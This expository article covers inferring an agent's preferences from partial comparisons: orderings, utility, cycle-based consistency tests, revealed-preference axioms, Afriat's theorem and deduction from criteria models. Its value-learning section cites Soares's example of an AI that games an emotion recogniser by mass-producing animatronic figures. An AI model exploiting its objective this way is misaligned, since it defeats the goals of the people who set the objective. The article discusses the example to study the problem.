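# Inferring an Agent's Preferences from a Limited Set of Comparisons

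## Preferences, comparisons and the problem of inference

Preference inference uses a limited number of comparisons between alternatives to work out how an agent ranks them. A comparison may be a statement by the agent ("I would rather have this one than that one") or a choice it made. Economists, logicians, statisticians and computer scientists all work on this task, and all face the practical difficulty that the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of alternatives. Ten alternatives make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950.

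Suppose Dana is moving to another city and wants a program to sign a lease for her on one of six flats, A to F. She has entered four statements: A is better than B, B is better than C, D is better than C, and D and E are equally good. She has entered nothing about F. Her statements cover four of the fifteen possible pairs. If her preferences are transitive, two more comparisons follow: A is better than C, and E is better than C because E is as good as D. The other nine pairs, including A and D, remain open. The program can rule out B and C, but it can't tell from her statements whether to sign for A, for D or E, or for F.

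### Better, equal and unranked

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) characterises preferences as subjective comparative evaluations: they belong to some agent, they concern value, and they set one thing against another. The logic rests on two relations. Strict preference, written A ≻ B, means that the agent judges A better than B. Indifference, A ~ B, means that the agent judges them equally good. Strict preference never runs in both directions, indifference always does, everything is as good as itself, and no pair can stand in both relations at once. Weak preference, A ≽ B, means "at least as good as". Logicians usually start from weak preference because the other two relations come out of it:

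- A ≻ B if and only if A ≽ B and not B ≽ A
- A ~ B if and only if A ≽ B and B ≽ A

A and B may also be unranked, meaning that neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds. This is different from a tie. F is unranked against both A and C. If the program treated those two pairs as ties, A would tie with F and F with C, so A would tie with C, which Dana's statements rule out.

All this assumes that the alternatives exclude one another. Someone who says she prefers having a dog to having a cat may mean that she would rather have only a dog than only a cat. If she already has a cat, she may mean that she would rather have both animals than the cat alone. It also matters how the alternatives are described. Whether a person prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to heat a room or build a shelter, so her real preference is between the results.

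### Kinds of ordering

A set of preferences is an ordering when it is transitive, meaning that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Orderings differ in whether they allow ties and gaps.

| Ordering | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preorder | Reflexive (everything is at least as good as itself) and transitive; ties and gaps allowed | Dana's flats: D ties with E, both beat C, and F has no place yet |
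| Partial order | A preorder without ties between different alternatives | Flats ranked by rent and distance together, where the better flat must be no worse on either and no two flats match on both |
| Complete ordering | A preorder that ranks every pair; ties allowed | Flats ranked by rent alone, some with the same rent |
| Linear ordering | A complete ordering without ties | The finishing order of a race with no dead heat |

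Authors use different names for these orderings, which makes theorems harder to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, uses "complete ordering" only for orderings without ties and calls an ordering with ties a total preorder or weak ordering.

Dana never compared A with C, so the inference from her statements to A ≻ C depends entirely on transitivity. The philosopher Donald Davidson defended transitivity by analogy with length. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what measuring length meant, and he thought the same of "preferred to". His argument concerns how to interpret people, and people sometimes give intransitive answers.

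### What a utility function adds

A utility function assigns larger numbers to better alternatives, so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when A ≻ B. Every complete ordering of a finite set has a utility function. One such function assigns each alternative the number of alternatives that it is at least as good as. Some orderings of infinite sets have none. For example, no utility function represents the preferences of an agent who ranks bundles of two continuously divisible goods by the amount of the first good and considers the second only to break ties.

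The numbers make it possible to use the mathematics of maximisation, but only their order matters in an *ordinal* utility function. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for flats A, B and C represent the same preferences as scores of 1,000, 2 and 1.

A *cardinal* utility function also gives meaning to the differences between utilities, and finding one requires asking Dana about more than sure outcomes. The usual method, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, uses lotteries. Suppose Dana finds flat B for certain exactly as good as a coin toss between A and C. Then u(B) is halfway between the other two utilities, so u(B) = ½u(A) + ½u(C). If she would give up B only for at least a 90% chance of A (and C otherwise), then u(B) = 0.9u(A) + 0.1u(C), which is much closer to u(A) than to u(C). The zero point and the unit remain arbitrary, as they are for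 temperature in Celsius. The method also assumes that Dana values a gamble at its expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. Her ranking of the flats gives no reason to believe that she does.

In the modern theory, the analyst starts with preferences and constructs either sort of number to fit them, so neither measures pleasure. Economists once thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure that explained preferences, but Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure it accurately and that social scientists should keep to ordinal comparisons.

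A utility function also leaves out the reasons for an agent's preferences. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. A utility function can assign high numbers to being vaccinated and to being free of flu, but it cannot record that she values the first because of the second.

Incomplete preferences cause a further problem. Real numbers are always comparable, so any single utility function for Dana's flats will give F a position that her preferences don't determine. At most, the function can respect the comparisons that exist, so that A ≻ B implies u(A) > u(B), but u(A) > u(B) does not imply A ≻ B. The solution is to keep *all* the utility functions that respect her statements and accept only the conclusions on which they agree.

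### Why a pair may be unranked

A pair of options is often missing from the record because nobody asked the agent to compare them. The agent's preferences can also have gaps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies by how the agent could fill them.

Sometimes a comparison has one answer that the agent has not yet found. Dana may be unsure whether she prefers A or D until she looks up the train times and realizes she prefers A. The encyclopedia calls such a gap uniquely resolvable, meaning that observation, reflection or logical inference will close it in only one way.

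Other gaps can be resolved in more than one way. If A has a balcony and D has a garden, Dana might come to prefer either, depending on which feature she thinks about first, and both rankings would fit her other preferences. She has no preference between A and D until being asked leads her to form one.

The remaining gaps are irresolvable, usually because the alternatives differ in ways that the agent cannot measure on a common scale. The encyclopedia's examples are comparing the death of two acquaintances with the death of one friend, and comparing the destruction of the pyramids at Giza with the extinction of the giant panda.

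A gap of any of these kinds may be harmless. Someone who knows that she prefers one of five objects to all the others has no need to rank the other four. Gaps cause problems when an agent must answer anyway. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reports that preference data for AI systems is normally gathered by *forced choice*, in which people cannot answer that two options are not comparable. The paper concludes that the current procedure is flawed from the start. That seems too strong for the uniquely resolvable cases, where a push to decide may be just what the person needs, but it is fair for the irresolvable ones. The paper adds that a perfectly rational person who is forced to rank incomparable things can look irrational. Separate tests are needed to tell the kinds of gap apart.

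### Attitudes and choices

There is an old dispute about whether a preference is something in an agent's head or a pattern in what the agent does. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) defend mentalism, the view that preferences and other mental states in social science capture real phenomena, against behaviourism, the view that they are only constructs that redescribe behaviour.

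The choice-based programme in economics is usually dated to 1938, when the young Paul Samuelson pointed out that the doubts about utility also applied to indifference, the concept that had replaced it. Economists no longer claimed to know by introspection how utility behaved, and many people would say that they could not know indifference that way either. He proposed to "start anew", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, and to define preference in terms of choice. He may never have been a committed behaviourist, however. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, reviews what Samuelson wrote on utility as a doctoral student at Harvard and finds that he advocated ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938.

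The main objection to defining preference by choice is that choices also depend on beliefs. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. His choice is the same in both cases, and only his state of mind differs. People also seem to have preferences between things they can never choose between, such as winning one lottery prize or another.

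Thoma (2020) replies in *In defence of revealed preference theory* that arguments from belief establish less than the critics think. A choice-based theorist has to include some psychology in the description of the options, but can still treat preference itself as essentially behavioural. In Ben's case, the theorist would presumably say that he chose what he took to be tuna. This handles the case, though the account now depends heavily on how the options are described.

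The dispute affects how to interpret contradictory choices. If choices *are* the preferences, a contradictory set shows that the agent has no ordering, and none of the choices can be a mistake. If choices and answers are only evidence of preferences, one of them may be a mistake, and it makes sense to look for the ordering behind them. The arithmetic of orderings is the same on both views. It also applies to machines and institutions, whose choices can follow an ordering even if, as mentalists say, they have no preferences in the full sense.

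### The value-learning problem

An AI system that acts on people's behalf is in the same position as the letting program, but with far more alternatives and higher stakes. The value-learning problem is that such a system must act on human values that nobody can write down in full, using only incomplete evidence, much of which is comparisons.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives an early statement of the problem, beginning with the risks of specifying values directly. One researcher had suggested training a simple system to recognise positive emotion in faces and voices, then building a more intelligent system to produce as much recognised emotion as possible. The second system would score highest by mass-producing cheap animatronic figures that set off the recogniser. Learning values from labelled examples avoids writing the goal by hand, but the examples may not settle how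 to rate the animatronics. A training set may rate happy people high and suffering people low and contain no animatronics, because nobody thought to include any. Soares wants a system that can notice what its data leave open and ask about it. This is also hard, because the system may not ask the important questions first. He imagines one that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and asks whether happy-looking things need brains only long after its operators have lost interest.

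De Font-Reaulx calls the part of the problem that concerns unseen cases the *value generalization problem*. Even a system that has understood every attitude a person has ever shown still lacks the person's attitude to everything else. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, and has never had occasion to demonstrate it. But he is more hopeful than most, because he thinks human values have a structure that makes them predictable. If Miriam values vaccination only as protection against flu, its value to her is

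V(vaccinated) = [P(flu | not vaccinated) − P(flu | vaccinated)] × [V(no flu) − V(flu)].

If she believes that the injection cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, it is worth 6% of what avoiding flu is worth to her, and we can work this out without observing her choices. The same reasoning applies to the scorpion, but it works so well because health and bodily safety both count against scorpions. The formula takes the person's basic values and beliefs as inputs. When two basic values conflict, it gives no answer until we know how the person trades one against the other, and comparisons are an obvious way to find out.

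Some critics object to the whole approach. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, observe that the main methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (which trains an AI system against a model fitted to human comparisons), assume that a reward or utility function represents human preferences well. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so preferences should not be treated as basic. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) also objects to developers substituting preferences for values, and to current methods treating preferences as if they were uniform and unchanging. Even if both papers are right, comparisons would still be indirect evidence about values.

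### Two formal questions

We can ask whether a list of comparisons is consistent and what follows from it. Both questions are purely formal, so their answers don't depend on what preferences turn out to be.

The answers to both questions depend on the *model class*, the set of orderings that the analyst is prepared to attribute to the agent. If the analyst assumes only that Dana has some complete ordering, there are 4,683 candidates for six flats, counting those with ties, and 41 of them agree with all four of her statements. Each of the 41 is a *completion* of her statements. Statements with at least one completion are a *consistent set*. A *deduction* is a conclusion that holds in every completion. A beats C in all 41, so it is a deduction that Dana prefers A to C. A beats D in 25, ties with D in 7 and loses to D in 9, so there is no deduction about how she ranks that pair. Reading 25 out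 of 41 as mild evidence for A treats the count as a probability, which is correct only if the 41 orderings are equally likely, and nothing Dana said supports that assumption.

Now suppose she adds that C is better than A. No ordering satisfies all five statements, so every conclusion follows from them trivially, and asking what follows is no longer useful. We therefore have to check that the statements are consistent before drawing conclusions from them.

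A narrower model class allows more deductions from the same statements. Suppose F is cheaper than A and nearer to Dana's work. An analyst who assumes she cares only about rent and distance can deduce that she prefers F to A without asking her. The deduction is valid, but its conclusion will be wrong if F is above a nightclub and she is a light sleeper.

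## When a set of comparisons is consistent

An analyst could check whether Dana's statements are consistent by going through all 4,683 orderings of six flats, but twenty flats have about 2.7 × 10²¹ orderings, which is too many to check. A much quicker test uses only the statements, assuming for now that the model class contains every complete ordering.

### Statements as arrows

A set of comparisons can be represented as a graph in which each alternative is a point. A statement x ≽ y is a weak arrow from x to y, and x ≻ y is a strict arrow from x to y. Indifference is two weak arrows, one in each direction. Dana's four statements give strict arrows from A to B, from B to C and from D to C, and weak arrows from D to E and from E to D. F has no arrows.

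A cycle is any route along the arrows that returns to its starting point. The statements are consistent exactly when no cycle contains a strict arrow. Economists often call this condition Suzumura consistency, after Kotaro Suzumura, who introduced the idea in 1976. Caradonna and Chambers (2024) use it in this form in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, with separate relations for the weak and strict statements.

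Suppose a collector says of three paintings that b ≽ c, c ≻ d and d ≽ b. The arrows run from b to c to d and back to b, and the one from c to d is strict. Since d is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c, transitivity makes d at least as good as c. But she said that c was better than d, so no ordering fits. If she had said c ≽ d instead, every arrow in the cycle would be weak, and the only ordering that fits would rank all three paintings equally.

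Looking only for cycles of strict statements would miss the collector's contradiction, because she made just one strict statement.

Suzumura's version of the condition starts from a single list of weak statements and counts x as strictly better than y if the list contains x ≽ y but not y ≽ x. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) confirms that this is equivalent to the version with two relations when the strict relation is derived from the weak one in this way. This rule is harmless if the list is complete, but it produces false contradictions when the list is partial. For example, the list b ≽ c, c ≽ d, d ≽ b does not contain c ≽ b, so a program following the rule would conclude that the collector strictly prefers b to c, even though nobody asked her about the reverse. It would then report a contradiction in three statements that are consistent. A program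 that works from partial data should draw a strict arrow only when the agent has expressed a strict preference.

Bossert and Suzumura (2009) explain in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality* that consistency is also exactly what an agent needs to avoid a *money pump*. This is a series of trades that costs the agent money and leaves it with what it had at the start. Suppose the collector owns d and accepts any swap that leaves her at least as well off. She pays a small sum to exchange d for c, then exchanges c for b and b for d at no charge. She now has d again and less money. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes her preferences irrational, but either way no ordering represents them.

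### Why passing the test is enough

An ordering must exist whenever no cycle contains a strict arrow, though this is less obvious. The basic result is Szpilrajn's extension theorem of 1930. In the form economists use, every preorder has a completion. Bossert and Suzumura report that Kenneth Arrow stated this form without proof in 1951 and that Hansson published a proof in 1968.

The proof takes an unranked pair, x and y, and adds x ≽ y. Transitivity then requires adding a ≽ b whenever a ≽ x and y ≽ b. These additions could overturn an existing strict preference only if y ≽ x already held, and it didn't, because the pair was unranked. The result is a preorder with fewer unranked pairs, so repeating the step on a finite set eventually ranks every pair. For infinite sets, the proof needs the axiom of choice.

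Dana said A ≻ B and B ≻ C but never A ≻ C, so her statements are not a preorder and Szpilrajn's theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Suzumura's generalisation doesn't require transitivity. It shows that a set of statements has a completion if and only if it is consistent in his sense.

*A Simple Proof of Suzumura's Extension Theorem for Finite Domains With Applications* (Lahiri, 2002) gives a short proof for finite sets that also constructs an ordering. An alternative x dominates y if some route along the arrows leads from x to y and none leads back. The top layer contains every undominated alternative. Each following layer contains the remaining alternatives that are dominated only by alternatives in higher layers, and this continues until none remain. Dana's top layer is A, D, E and F, followed by B and then C.

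Ranking the flats by layer satisfies all her statements, and the method works for any consistent set of comparisons. If an arrow runs from x to y, anything that dominates x also dominates y, so y can't be removed before x. If the arrow is strict, consistency rules out a route back from y to x, so x dominates y and y can be removed only after x.

The layered ordering proves that Dana's statements are consistent, but it is only one of their 41 completions, and nothing she said supports its ties between A, D and F. A program that used it to choose a flat would be relying on preferences she never expressed.

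Arrow also proved that if a preorder ranks no two members of a group, then *any* ordering of that group is part of some completion. Dana's statements imply nothing about how A, D and F compare with one another, so all 13 orderings of those three, counting ties, remain possible. Fewer orderings of A, D and E are possible, because D and E must stay together.

### Checking a long list

A long list of statements can contain too many cycles to examine one by one. In *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma use strongly connected components instead. A strongly connected component is a group of alternatives, as large as possible, in which you can follow arrows from any member to any other. Every cycle lies within one component, and every arrow within a component is part of a cycle. The statements are therefore consistent if and only if no strict arrow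 has both ends in the same component.

Robert Tarjan's 1972 algorithm finds all the components in a single search. It follows the arrows from point to point, numbering the points as it reaches them. When an arrow leads back to a numbered point on the current route, it completes a cycle, and the algorithm works backwards to collect the whole component. The running time grows in proportion to the number of points plus the number of arrows.

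The usual check for purchase data first worked out every indirect comparison, which takes about n³ steps for n purchases with a straightforward algorithm. Talla Nobibon and colleagues reduce this to about n² steps, which for 1,000 purchases means roughly a million steps instead of a billion. That is still linear in the number of arrows, since comparing every purchase with every other can produce about n² arrows.

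The components also show which statements conflict. If Dana adds C ≻ A to her four statements, then A, B and C form a component that contains three strict arrows. D and E form another component, with no strict arrows, and D ≻ C runs between the two. The conflict therefore involves only A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A. Withdrawing any one of these would restore consistency, but the arrows don't determine which one to withdraw.

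The test applies to statements about particular alternatives. Conditional statements are harder, because a single one can concern many pairs at once.

### Choices from budgets

Economists developed much of this theory for purchases. A shopper facing prices p buys a bundle x, which is a list of quantities. Its cost, written p·x, is the sum of each price times the corresponding quantity. The purchase gives a comparison between x and every other bundle that the shopper could have afforded with the same money:

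- If y would have cost no more than x, then x ≽ y.
- If y would have cost less than x, then x ≻ y.

The strict comparison needs an assumption about the shopper, and economists usually assume *local non-satiation*, meaning that some small change would always improve a bundle. If y was cheaper than x, the shopper could have afforded a slightly better version of y. She chose x, so x is at least as good as that version and therefore better than y. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) points out that some assumption of this kind is necessary, because a shopper who was indifferent between all bundles could buy anything without contradicting herself.

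Three axioms of revealed preference forbid different patterns of purchases:

| Axiom | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| Weak axiom (WARP) | Buying x when a different bundle y was affordable, and buying y when x was affordable |
| Strong axiom (SARP) | A cycle of any length in which each bundle was bought when the next, different one was affordable |
| Generalised axiom (GARP) | A cycle of any length that contains at least one strict comparison |

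Samuelson proposed the weak axiom in 1938 as part of his attempt to do without utility. Bossert and Suzumura recount that he soon suspected it was too weak, since it considers only two purchases at a time, and that Hendrik Houthakker published the extension to longer chains in 1950. With two goods, the weak axiom is enough to rule out longer cycles. With three goods it isn't. Suppose a shopper has £2 a day and buys one litre of one drink:

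| Day | Tea, per litre | Coffee, per litre | Juice, per litre | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £2 | £1 | £3 | Tea |
| Tuesday | £3 | £2 | £1 | Coffee |
| Wednesday | £1 | £3 | £2 | Juice |

She bought tea when coffee was cheaper, coffee when juice was cheaper, and juice when tea was cheaper. No two of these purchases conflict. When she bought coffee, for example, she couldn't afford a litre of tea. Her choices satisfy the weak axiom but form a cycle of three strict preferences, which violates the other two axioms.

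The strong and generalised axioms treat ties differently. Under the strong axiom, any affordable bundle that the shopper passed over must be worse than the one she bought, so each budget has a single best bundle. The generalised axiom, which is the cycle test applied to purchases, allows a passed-over bundle to be equally good if it cost the same as the one she bought.

Two purchases are enough to violate all three axioms. Suppose that at prices (1, 2) a shopper buys the bundle (1, 2), meaning one unit of the first good and two of the second, and that at prices (2, 1) she buys (2, 1).

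- At prices (1, 2), she spent 1×1 + 2×2 = 5. The bundle (2, 1) would have cost 1×2 + 2×1 = 4.
- At prices (2, 1), she spent 2×2 + 1×1 = 5. The bundle (1, 2) would have cost 2×1 + 1×2 = 4.

Each time, she could have bought the other bundle and had money left over. Her choices therefore imply both (1, 2) ≻ (2, 1) and (2, 1) ≻ (1, 2), and no ordering can satisfy both.

### Afriat's theorem

Purchases that satisfy the generalised axiom fit some ordering. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that they also fit a particularly well-behaved utility function. Write pₜ for the prices and xₜ for the bundle at purchase t. His theorem makes these three claims equivalent:

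1. The purchases satisfy the generalised axiom.
2. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for all purchases s and t.
3. There is a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function for which each xₜ was the best bundle the shopper could afford, or tied for best.

In the inequalities, uₜ is the utility of the bundle bought at t, and λₜ is roughly the value of an extra unit of money at that time. The term pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is the extra amount that xₛ would have cost. The inequality therefore means that xₛ can be better than xₜ by at most the value of that extra money. If xₛ would have been cheaper, it must be worse by at least the value of the saving.

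For the shopper who violated the axioms, the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ must be positive.

Now suppose she had bought more of whichever good was cheaper, choosing (2, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 2) at prices (2, 1). Each bundle cost 4 when she bought it, and the other would have cost 5. Setting u₁ = u₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfies the inequalities, since both reduce to 0 ≤ 1. Afriat's construction then turns the numbers into a utility function:

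U(x) = the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) across all purchases t.

Each purchase sets a ceiling on the utility of every bundle, and U is the lowest of these ceilings. In this example, U is the smaller of a + 2b − 4 and 2a + b − 4, where a and b are the quantities of the two goods. At prices (1, 2) with 4 to spend, a + 2b can't exceed 4, so no affordable bundle has utility above 0. The bundle she bought, (2, 1), has utility exactly 0. The same reasoning works for her other purchase. With more data, a computer can find suitable numbers for the ceilings by linear programming, a standard method for solving problems with linear inequalities.

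A *concave* utility function assigns the average of two bundles a utility at least as high as the average of their utilities. Dziewulski and colleagues note that concavity has no further testable implications for purchases of this kind, although it seems like a substantial assumption to add to the existence of an ordering. If the purchases fit any locally non-satiated preference, they also fit a concave utility function. So no list of such purchases could show that an otherwise consistent shopper lacks a concave utility function, and a good fit is no evidence that she has one.

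### Measuring how far choices miss consistency

The generalised axiom only classifies a set of choices as consistent or inconsistent, so a shopper whose choices waste a penny can fail it just like one who wastes half her income. In 1973, Afriat proposed a measure of the size of the failure.

Suppose we count the purchase of x as evidence for x ≽ y only if y would have cost at most e times as much as x, where e is a number between 0 and 1, and as evidence for x ≻ y only if y would have cost less than e times as much. Lowering e removes comparisons. *Afriat's efficiency index* is the largest number, up to 1, such that no cycle with a strict comparison remains for any smaller e.

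In the two-purchase violation, each rejected bundle would have cost 4/5, or 0.8, of what the shopper spent. The two strict comparisons contradict each other if e is above 0.8, and both disappear if e is below 0.8. The index is therefore 0.8, which means an ordering can account for her choices if we allow that she may have wasted up to 20% of her money. The index for the three drink purchases is only 0.5, because each rejected drink was half the price of the one she bought.

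Experimenters use the index to score both people and language models, but a high score can be weak evidence of consistent preferences. Suppose a shopper's income rises so fast that each year's bundle would have been unaffordable in every earlier year. Her choices can then only show a preference for later bundles over earlier ones, so no cycle can form and she scores 1 whatever she buys. The index also depends only on the worst cycle, so one inconsistent pair of purchases among a thousand can lower it as much as a hundred equally inconsistent pairs.

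The Houtman–Maks index is instead based on the largest set of purchases that are consistent with one another. In the two-purchase example, either purchase alone is such a set. This index seems more natural for statements like Dana's, which have no prices attached, but it is much harder to compute. In *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues give an exact polynomial-time algorithm for Afriat's index and prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Houtman–Maks index to within any constant factor unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

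### Consistency depends on the model class

Statements can pass the cycle test and still fit no ordering in a narrower model class. The analyst in the earlier example assumes that Dana cares only about rent and distance, and so deduces that she prefers F to A. If Dana now tells the program that A is better than F, no cycle in her statements contains a strict arrow, but the statements are inconsistent with the analyst's assumption. She most likely cares about something else as well, such as the nightclub under F, and has not made a mistake.

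An analyst can build some assumptions into the cycle test by adding arrows. Caradonna and Chambers allow strict arrows to come from either such an assumption or the agent's choices. In this case, the analyst would add an arrow from F to A, and Dana's new statement would complete a cycle.

Expected utility needs a different test. Suppose a housing association allocates flats by lottery and Dana makes two statements:

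- B for certain is better than a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of C.
- A 25% chance of A and a 75% chance of C is better than a 50% chance of B and a 50% chance of C.

The statements concern four different lotteries, so their arrows don't meet and there can be no cycle. If Dana maximised expected utility, however, the statement about getting B for certain would mean that

u(B) > ½u(A) + ½u(C),

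and the other statement would mean that

¼u(A) + ¾u(C) > ½u(B) + ½u(C).

Subtracting ½u(C) from both sides of the latter and doubling the result gives ½u(A) + ½u(C) > u(B), which contradicts the former. No expected-utility agent could make both statements, whatever utilities it assigned to the flats.

Dana's answers violate the *independence axiom* of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The axiom requires that, for all lotteries p, q and r and every probability α above zero, p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r. In other words, mixing the same third lottery into both options must not change which one the agent prefers. Dana's second pair of lotteries is her first pair with a 50% chance of C mixed into each, but her preference reversed.

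A cycle is a special case of this kind of contradiction. Adding u(b) ≥ u(c), u(c) > u(d) and u(d) ≥ u(b) cancels every term and leaves 0 > 0. In the lottery example, the terms cancel only if we double one of the inequalities. A test for expected utility has to search for weighted cancellations like this one, and linear programming can do this when there are finitely many outcomes.

Whether an assumption is testable also depends on the type of data. Purchases at fixed prices can't refute concavity without also refuting the ordering, but direct comparisons can. Someone painting a room might say they prefer two tins of blue paint to one blue and one yellow, and also prefer two tins of yellow to that mix. These comparisons contain no cycle, but they aren't *convex*. Convex preferences, which every concave utility function produces, require the average of two bundles to be at least as good as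 the worse of them. One tin of each colour is the average of the other two bundles, and this person ranks it below both. *Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2025) characterises the sets of weak and strict comparisons that extend to a convex preference and gives an efficient algorithm for checking them.

Sometimes the contradiction appears only when the analyst tries to fill a gap. In an example from Caradonna and Chambers, an agent compares endless schedules of fruit, with one kind of fruit in each period. The analyst assumes that its preferences are *stationary*, meaning that adding the same fruit to the front of two schedules never changes which is better. For two schedules x and y, the agent's choices show that:

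- apple then x ≻ banana then y
- banana then x ≻ apple then y
- cherries then y ≻ dragonfruit then x
- dragonfruit then y ≻ cherries then x

These choices contain no cycle, and the agent has never compared x with y directly. A complete ordering must rank them somehow. If y ≽ x, stationarity makes "banana then y" at least as good as "banana then x", and "apple then y" at least as good as "apple then x". Combined with the apple and banana choices, this gives

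apple then x ≻ banana then y ≽ banana then x ≻ apple then y ≽ apple then x,

which is a cycle. If x ≽ y, the cherry and dragonfruit choices produce a cycle in the same way. No stationary ordering fits, because there is no acceptable way to rank x and y.

In Szpilrajn's proof, an unranked pair could be ranked either way without creating a cycle. Stationarity removes that guarantee because each new comparison implies infinitely many others, one for every fruit or sequence of fruits that could come first. Caradonna and Chambers therefore work with sets of restrictions instead of single arrows, and combine them by a rule related to methods from automated theorem proving. They prove that a no-cycle condition on these sets is necessary and sufficient for the comparisons to be consistent. Their test also covers the independence axiom and any other assumption that requires rankings to stay the same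 under a given family of transformations.

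## What can be deduced from the comparisons already made

A deduction has to hold in every ordering in the model class that fits the agent's statements. A program can use the consistency test to find deductions without listing those orderings.

### Deduction by contradiction

To find out whether Dana must prefer A to C, suppose she doesn't. In a complete ordering, this means C ≽ A. Adding this to her four statements makes the arrows run from A to B to C and back to A, and two of them are strict. No ordering fits all five statements, so A ≻ C follows from the original four.

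In *Towards Fast Algorithms for the Preference Consistency Problem Based on Hierarchical Models*, George, Wilson and O'Sullivan (2024) distinguish the preference consistency problem, which is to decide whether any model fits a set of statements, from the preference deduction problem, which is to decide whether a further statement holds in every model that fits them. A statement follows from a consistent set exactly when adding its negation makes the set inconsistent, so a program that solves either problem can solve the other. The negation of x ≽ y is y ≻ x, and the negation of x ≻ y is y ≽ x.

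Wilson, George and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Computation and Complexity of Preference Inference Based on Hierarchical Models*, give a short proof that a statement follows from a set of comparisons exactly when no ordering fits the set after the statement's negation is added. If every ordering that fits the original set satisfies the statement, then none of them satisfies its negation, so nothing fits the enlarged set. Conversely, if nothing fits the enlarged set, every ordering that fits the original set violates the negation and therefore satisfies the statement. This last step requires complete orderings, because an ordering that leaves x and y unranked relative to each other satisfies neither x ≽ y nor its negation, y ≻ x.

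When the model class contains every complete ordering, very little follows. To test x ≽ y, we add a strict arrow from y to x, which completes a cycle only if some route already leads from x to y. To test x ≻ y, we add a weak arrow, which causes a contradiction only if the route from x to y contains a strict arrow. For two different alternatives, then:

- x ≽ y follows exactly when a route leads from x to y.
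- x ≻ y follows exactly when such a route contains a strict arrow.

These are just the consequences of transitivity. Dana's nine open pairs will stay open however long the program computes.

If an agent makes only weak statements, no strict preference can be deduced from them, because the ordering that ties everything satisfies them all. This holds in every model class that includes complete indifference. To rule something out, a program must collect at least one strict preference.

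### Counting completions

Some conclusions that don't follow still hold in most completions. Suppose an agent says only that a ≻ b and c ≻ d. Leaving out ties, six orderings fit:

- a, b, c, d
- a, c, b, d
- a, c, d, b
- c, a, b, d
- c, a, d, b
- c, d, a, b

No chain of comparisons leads from a to d, so a ≻ d can't be deduced, but a comes before d in five of the six rankings consistent with the statements. This may suggest, perhaps misleadingly, that the statements support a ≻ d to degree 5/6.

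As with Dana's completions, this count treats the orderings as equally likely, meaning that before the agent said anything, she was as likely to have any one ranking as any other. Learning that she loves one cheap, quiet flat would then give no reason to expect her to like a similar one. The assumption also means that we learn nothing from her choice of what to mention, so the count will be inaccurate if people tend to mention only their strongest preferences.

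The fractions also depend on whether we allow ties and which options we include. If we allow ties, the same two statements have 13 completions, and a beats d in 11 of them. In Dana's case, A beats D in 25 of 41 completions, or 61%. If we leave out flat F, which she has never compared with anything, A beats D in three of the five remaining completions, or 60%. The change is small, but a flat she has said nothing about shouldn't affect our estimate of how she ranks two others.

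Exact counting is also slow. Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that counting the tie-free completions of a partial order is #P-complete. It is therefore as hard as any problem of counting solutions that can each be checked quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that a fast method exists. A program can estimate the fractions by sampling completions at random, but treating those fractions as probabilities still requires a justification.

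### Orderings built from criteria

An analyst can deduce more by narrowing the model class, usually by assuming that the agent ranks alternatives by a few known criteria. George and colleagues illustrate this with three desserts, rated by the percentage of the recommended daily intake of calories, sugar and fat in each. Lower percentages are better.

| | Apple pie | Chocolate cake | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|
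| Calories | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Sugar | 23 | 23 | 16 |
| Fat | 20 | 17 | 24 |

There are several ways to get from the criteria to an ordering:

- *Pareto dominance* assumes only that a dessert is at least as good as another if it is no worse on any criterion.
- A *weighted sum* gives each criterion a fixed weight of zero or more. The dessert with the lowest weighted total is best.
- A *lexicographic model* lists criteria in order of importance. The agent compares two desserts on the most important criterion and looks at the next one only to break a tie.
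- A *hierarchical model* is a lexicographic model in which several criteria can share a level. The agent adds up the scores at each level before comparing.

For example, a hierarchical model might put sugar and fat together at the top and calories below them. The totals for sugar and fat are 43 for pie, 40 for cake and 40 for ice cream. Pie comes last, and calories break the tie in favour of ice cream. In these papers, lexicographic and hierarchical models may also leave out criteria that the agent ignores.

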